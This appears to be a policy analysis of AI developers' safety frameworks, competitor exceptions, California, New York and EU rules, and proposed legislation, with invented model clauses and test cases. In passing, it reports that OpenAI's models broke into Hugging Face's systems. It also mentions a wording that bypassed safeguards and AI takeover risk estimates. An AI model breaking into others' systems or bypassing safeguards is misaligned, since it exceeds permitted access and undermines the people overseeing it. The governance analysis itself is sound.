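OpenAI divides its commitments between two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its competitor exception, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The safety advisory group, the executives and various senior officers can propose changes to the second document, and the legal department oversees the process. The company presents material changes "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI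 Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The text does not explicitly require either body's approval.

OpenAI promises to publish a material change, with its justification, within 30 days of making it. A weaker rule could be in force for a month before anyone outside the company knew. Anthropic's procedure is faster, but the company promises to record only what changed, not why.

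The companies differ more in who can stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the safety advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. Under commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power would be harder for OpenAI to remove than a line in a voluntary policy, because public officials would have to be involved.

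### A threshold met in November

In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its policy, apparently the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

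An outside review had already suggested that the judgment was a close one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which requires progress to double in speed. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

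Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July. The July version made clear that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall pace of AI progress was steady or slowing, however much AI tools were contributing. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the revision did not put it out of reach, even if, as a sceptic might suspect, that was the aim.

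The February rewrite matters most in this situation. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to secure a model that dramatically accelerated AI research against state-backed thieves, or pause if it could not. The November finding depends on models that do not exist yet, so the old rule might not have applied immediately. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and use AI to check the records for threats, including from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and Risk Reports with outside review. It recommends the stronger security standard to the industry but says it cannot commit to it "unilaterally".

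### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. As enacted, it gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

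The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it must record how and why they changed their framework, and give the updated version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. For breaches of the Act itself, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

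The American laws mainly require a company to explain a weaker commitment, and do not stop it from adopting one. They may even encourage amendment, because a company risks a penalty if it breaks its framework but not if it first rewrites the framework and publishes a reason. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. A $1 million penalty is about a thousandth of one percent of that. A European fine could be far larger. The European rules also limit how weak a framework can become, because a developer has to keep the most serious risks at an acceptable level as well as describe how it manages them.

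Even the duty to explain may not apply to every promise. Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it says that its voluntary policy may serve some of them too. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, the company could probably delete it without having to justify this to any regulator. The same may be true of OpenAI, which also has two documents. A company has an understandable reason to keep the two documents separate, because it may be willing to promise more when missing a goal is not an offence. But separating them also makes the promises that go beyond the law the easiest to withdraw.

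### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Legislation could put a commitment beyond the company's power to amend. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for such legislation in November 2026, and in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* he outlines a law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his reason: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

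The proposals are as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
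- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for instance by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The power to block models is the largest departure from current practice. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when using it, so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. A company that wanted to go ahead with a blocked model would have to persuade the regulator rather than change its own rule. It could still lobby for a weaker law, but competitors and critics could object before the law changed.

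For the speed limit, Amodei suggests making companies wait before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei has perhaps 60 to 90 days in mind. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days, less than a quarter of that. The shorter period fits his argument that competition limits what one company can do alone, but Anthropic has not yet tried to follow the longer wait it is asking for.

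He would let states go further than Congress in most areas. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The prospects for a federal bill are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one public affairs professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

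Amodei presents several of Anthropic's recent decisions as first steps towards the same principles. The company has postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

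The delay may not have cost Anthropic much. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to other news. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until it does, the company can abandon them without amending its policy.

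## Writing an exception for an AI safety commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a typical AI safety commitment. If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This wording is loose, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so it has little need for an exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

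An exception only means something if the commitment itself is precise. The following one is invented for illustration:

> The company will not deploy a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon unless its safeguards stop at least 99 percent of misuse attempts in an outside test.

The exceptions to it described below are also illustrative, and no company has adopted them. Many of their terms come from other fields or from published proposals, but the numbers and the combination of terms are new.

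### When a departure reduces danger

Departing from a safety commitment would sometimes make people safer. If terrorists have released a pathogen, for example, a public health agency may urgently need answers that an AI model's safeguards normally block, and waiting could lead to deaths. More often, a company will want to depart from its commitment because a rival has weaker safeguards. A company that waits in that situation mostly loses money and market position.

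One procedure cannot serve both purposes. If it is fast enough for an outbreak, companies will use it to keep up with rivals, and if it is slow enough to restrain them, it will be useless in an outbreak. A protective exception could work as follows:

- A specific attack or outbreak is under way or imminent, the model could help to stop it, and nothing that the commitment permits would work as well.
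- A named safety officer with no responsibility for sales approves the departure.
- Only named defenders get access, only to the functions they need, and the company charges them nothing.
- The officer tells the head of an outside panel within an hour. Within seven days the company publishes the purpose of the departure, who is using the model and what will bring the departure to an end.
- Access ends after 72 hours unless a majority of the panel extends it, for up to 14 days at a time.
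- If the panel later finds that there was no genuine emergency, the company must ask first for the next year.

The trigger and the one-hour report follow the American emergency rule for nuclear plants. Free access removes most of the commercial temptation to invoke the exception, and the sanction leaves the exception available for a real emergency. A rival's progress never counts as an emergency, though a rival's model may cause one. If criminals are using that model to plan an attack, for example, the company can use its own model to help the police but cannot relax its own model's safeguards for everyone else.

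The public statement comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban large AI training runs until humanity can safely build AI much smarter than people. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build it anyway, a member state could sabotage or even bomb the facilities as a last resort. That state would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and an executive council would review the action afterwards.

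Acting first is much easier to defend when the action is 72 hours of access to a model than when it is an air strike, which nobody can reverse. The treaty's reviewers are also less independent. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would be the council's first members and would act by unanimous consensus, so each could presumably block a finding against itself.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

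A competitive exception should be slow, costly and subject to outside approval.

| Term | Rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the rival | The rival has released its model. Two outside testers find that it has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards stop fewer than 98 percent of attempts | The 1936 naval treaty's requirement of an actual or authorised ship |
| Added risk | All companies' departures in response to this rival together add less than 5 percent to total misuse | OpenAI's condition on overall risk, with a number added |
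| Floor | The company's safeguards always stop at least 98 percent of attempts, and its protections against theft stay in place | New, though Anthropic keeps its existing biological protections whatever rivals do |
| Approval | Seven of the nine members of an outside panel, which can refuse | Ackerman's thresholds and the Columbia board's independent authority |
| Waiting period | 60 days from publication of the request | Treaty withdrawal clauses |
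| Expiry | 120 days, or 14 days after the rival's safeguards reach 98 percent, if that is sooner | Sunset clauses |
| Renewal | Once only, with eight votes and a new outside report on misuse | Ackerman's rising thresholds and the cap on trade safeguards |
| Reuse | Not for six months after a departure ends | The trade safeguards rule |
| Publication | The request, test results, votes and reasons, without details that would help attackers | OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment |
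| Cost of use | 10 percent of the model's revenue during the departure goes to defence against biological attacks, and the chief executive loses that year's bonus | Trade compensation and Obstfeld's personal penalty |
| Amendment | Any weakening needs eight votes and six months' notice, and does not apply to models already in training | New, with a notice period as long as the landmine convention's |

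The evidence rule covers only released models, which outsiders can test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, although the framework itself is broader. The company invoking the exception has to prove its case, and a rival's refusal to answer questions does not count as proof.

The floor probably limits the harm from an exception more than any other term. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60 percent of misuse attempts, the company's stop 99 percent, and half of all misusers use the company's model. If the company only had to stay ahead of its rival, it could drop to 61 percent, and total successful misuse would rise by 93 percent. A floor of 98 percent would limit the rise to 2.4 percent.

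A floor also makes it less important to know which model criminals prefer. In this example, the increase stays below 5 percent unless more than two thirds of misusers use the company's model. Other companies' departures count towards the same 5 percent, so several small increases cannot add up to a large one.

To protect the panel from voting blocs, no organisation should appoint more than three of the nine members, and AI companies should appoint none. If three members always vote together, a seven-vote rule with the error rates of the earlier voting example approves 2 percent of unjustified requests and 72 percent of justified ones. A bloc of six raised the approval rate for unjustified requests to 20 percent.

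Requiring seven votes will therefore block more than a quarter of justified requests. That seems acceptable, because a wrong refusal mainly costs the company revenue, while a wrong approval could help somebody kill a great many people. Requiring eight votes for renewals would block about half of the justified ones, but by then the company will have had several months to find another solution.

The text must also clearly name the body that can refuse, which some companies have not done. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

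The waiting period should be long enough for other people to do what they need to do during it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses this approach to choose the notice period for leaving a treaty that limits AI training. He imagines that a country outside the treaty has enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice to let members respond in time. When a rival releases a model, testers have to examine it, the panel has to decide, and the rival may be able to fix its safeguards. Sixty days should usually be enough for the tests and the decision, though perhaps not for the fix.

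The payment is a rough substitute for the harm, which nobody can calculate. If a model earns $500 million a month, the company would pay $50 million for each month of departure. Revenue is a better basis than profit because companies have more freedom in how they report profit. The money funds defence against the danger the company is adding to. A company willing to pay still needs seven votes for approval.

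An amendment releases the company permanently, so it should be harder to obtain than a departure lasting 120 days. The company can still tighten the commitment whenever it likes. If the company and the panel disagree about whether a change weakens the commitment, the panel decides.

### Three published designs

A competitor exception lets a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a proposal from GovAI, calls for the opposite response. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops training and deploying it, and the others pause work on similar models. The developers then study the problem, add protections, and resume only when they meet a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

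Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause: public pressure alone, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They find the shared auditor particularly promising. It would test every participant's models, tell the others about a failure and decide when work could resume. It might also reduce antitrust risk, since the companies would not have to discuss their plans with each other.

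If all the leading companies joined such a scheme, few would need a competitive exception. But a company that is ahead might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and one that is behind might do so to catch up. The model clause is meant for situations where a dangerous developer stays outside the scheme. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that, under voluntary pausing, one such developer might be enough to cause severe harm.

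MIRI's draft treaty is stricter toward outsiders. A member can leave because of "extraordinary events", as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them, so it leaves without the means to do what the treaty bans. After leaving, it still faces sabotage or attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

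This would make leaving pointless for a country that wants to join a race, and the treaty instead lets members respond to a rival's progress by stopping the rival. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably stop a rival, so he allows a much quicker exit. He rates "extraordinary events" clauses as poor both at tracking the real level of risk and at letting others verify that the condition holds. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

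The two designs also differ in what happens if members cannot agree. Finke's limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out when development could safely continue. If members had not accepted the organisation's conditions by then, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. MIRI's treaty has no end date, and only a consensus of the executive council can amend it. A deadlock would probably end the restraint under Finke's plan but prolong it under the treaty. In the model clause, a deadlock leaves the ordinary safeguards in force, because a departure needs seven votes to begin and eight to continue.

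The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes limits that the US government would impose on American companies. One option reserves most of their computing power for serving customers and for published safety research. Another stops them from using a model for AI research until about nine months after they finish training it. The most ambitious sets a maximum risk of catastrophe, and outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk.

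That last option includes something close to an escalator clause, since the government could raise the maximum if China accelerated. The project's example allows each of three companies an average risk of about 1 percent a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks are independent, the combined risk over a year is about 30 percent. Doubling the monthly limit would raise it to about 52 percent. An exception with such large consequences needs a standard of proof, a cap and an expiry date, which this tentative proposal lacks.

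### Four test cases

Suppose that a company adopts the model clause on January 1, 2027. The following cases are invented, apart from the comparisons with real events.

**A rival releases an unsafeguarded model.** On March 1 a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop only 60 percent of misuse attempts. The company's board publishes a request on March 8 to lower its own standard to 98 percent. Two outside testers confirm the facts on April 5, and the panel approves the request on April 19 by seven votes to two. The departure begins on May 7. On June 30 the rival brings its safeguards up to 98 percent, so the company has to restore its original standard by July 14. It cannot use the exception again until January 14, 2028. If the model earns $500 million a month, the ten-week departure costs the company about $110 million.

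The company gets very little for its money. With slightly looser safeguards, it may refuse fewer legitimate questions from biologists, but many companies would find the price too high to apply. This is a bad result if criminals have already switched to the rival's free, downloadable model. The company's strict safeguards would then stop hardly anyone, and honest researchers might also switch to the unsafe model to get answers. Giving verified researchers special access would help, and would not require an exception if the safeguards still passed the test.

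On June 3 a newspaper reports that a foreign laboratory has secretly built a far more capable model. The company asks to release its own new model before the safeguards are ready. On June 10 the panel refuses by seven votes to two. Even a unanimous vote could not have approved the request, because the foreign model has not been released and nobody outside the laboratory can test it.

The refusal is right for this commitment even if the rumour is true. A secret foreign model doesn't give terrorists the help they could otherwise get only from the company's model, so releasing that model with poor protection would add the full risk. The release would also do little to close the research gap.

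For a commitment that limits training, the same rule could have very bad results. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, so a 60-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead. If the rumour were true, the country would be held back while its rival overtook it, much as a stricter standard of proof would have held back the British and American navies in 1938. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning their treaty. Governments are better placed to make that choice than a company or its panel, because they have intelligence agencies and answer to voters.

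**A government asks for an exemption in secret.** On October 4 a defence ministry tells the company that a biological attack is imminent. It wants unrestricted access for twelve analysts and asks the company to tell nobody. The safety officer approves 72 hours of access under the protective exception and informs the head of the panel. Only three panel members have security clearance, so they alone consider an extension on October 6, and they approve it two to one.

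The rule for secret votes determines whether that is enough. On the earlier assumptions, a simple majority of three would approve 22 percent of unjustified requests. Requiring all three votes reduces this to 2.7 percent but blocks about half of the justified requests. Unanimity seems the better choice because secrecy removes public scrutiny and most of the panel. The access therefore ends on October 7. Within 90 days, the company has to announce that it used the exception, without giving details.

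If the threat was real and the analysts needed another day, this could be a disaster. Having more members with security clearances would reduce the danger, but the government grants the clearances and could use them to choose its own reviewers. The clause also does not cover a lawful government order, as opposed to a request, because a private promise cannot override the law. The company should then record the order and disclose its existence as soon as the law allows.

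**A flaw in the company's own safeguards.** On November 8 the company's staff discover a wording that gets around its safeguards, which now stop only 90 percent of attempts. Neither exception should apply, because the company is responsible for the flaw, just as a company cannot plead force majeure after flooding its own factory. The clause needs a separate repair rule. The company must restrict the affected functions at once and tell the panel within a day, and it pays no penalty if it found and reported the flaw itself. The company blocks advanced biology questions on the afternoon of November 8. On November 12 the panel votes six to three to restore them for hospitals, a decision that needs only a simple majority. Other users regain access on November 29, when the repaired safeguards pass a new test.

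OpenAI followed a similar sequence after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It immediately stopped running advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored more limited code execution and examined each kind of work before letting it resume. Under its new monitoring system, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

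The repair rule works less well if flaws are common, and they may be. Finke describes a safeguard that no tester defeated on all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A company that had to switch off part of its product every few weeks would frustrate honest users and might stop looking for flaws. Waiving the penalty helps, but suspending service still hurts the company. A lower standard that the company can reliably meet may protect people better than a 99 percent standard that it often fails to meet.

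### Objections

The most obvious complaint is that outsiders are too slow. The delay is deliberate for competitive requests, and the protective exception lets the company act first. Rules can also make outsiders work quickly. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Evaluators who already work inside a company, as they now do at Anthropic, could give a panel much of what it needs within days. Testing a rival's model will still take weeks, and a company may lose customers while it waits.

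Reviewers may also come to serve the people they review. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies will press assessors to call their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist. It adds that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to every company. Both risks are good reasons to rely on fixed limits where possible. Under the model clause, even a panel that always obeyed the company could not approve safeguards below 98 percent or a departure longer than 240 days.

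Such a panel could still do damage by approving every request and renewal, which would keep the weaker standard in force for more than half of the time, or by voting to amend the clause after six months' notice. Many companies also have little experience of independent oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for involving internal auditors. But they calculate that a company adopting the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, so better oversight does not depend on untried ideas.

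The objection that a strict clause will not survive is harder to answer. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without using the exception it had written. A company's board could likewise delete the model clause, including the amendment rule, unless something outside the company prevented it. A contract would help, but Alaga and Schuett point out that courts often cannot force a party to perform, so a company may prefer to break its promise and pay. They suggest penalties that are closely tied to revenue and large enough to deter this. A commitment to a public authority, like the one OpenAI made to state attorneys general, is probably stronger.

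But a company has to agree to such an arrangement, and the stricter the clause, the less likely it is to do so. The model clause is meant to be bearable, so it covers a single danger and leaves the company free to compete in every other way. That may not be enough for a company that is falling behind a careless rival, and only a law that binds both of them would remove the pressure.

Williams and Freund defended Anthropic's February rewrite partly by arguing that an honest statement of intent is better than a promise nobody will keep. They are right about some commitments, because no company can promise to protect its models from every government's spies or to slow the whole industry down. Google DeepMind's framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless other companies adopt them too.

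Biological safeguards are different because a company can install them whatever its rivals do, so it can honestly promise them instead of only stating an intention. Outsiders also have trouble holding a company to an intention. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and a company that considers pausing and then carries on has done what it said it would. It would be more useful for a company to promise the safeguards it controls, with a narrow exception, and publish intentions about the rest.
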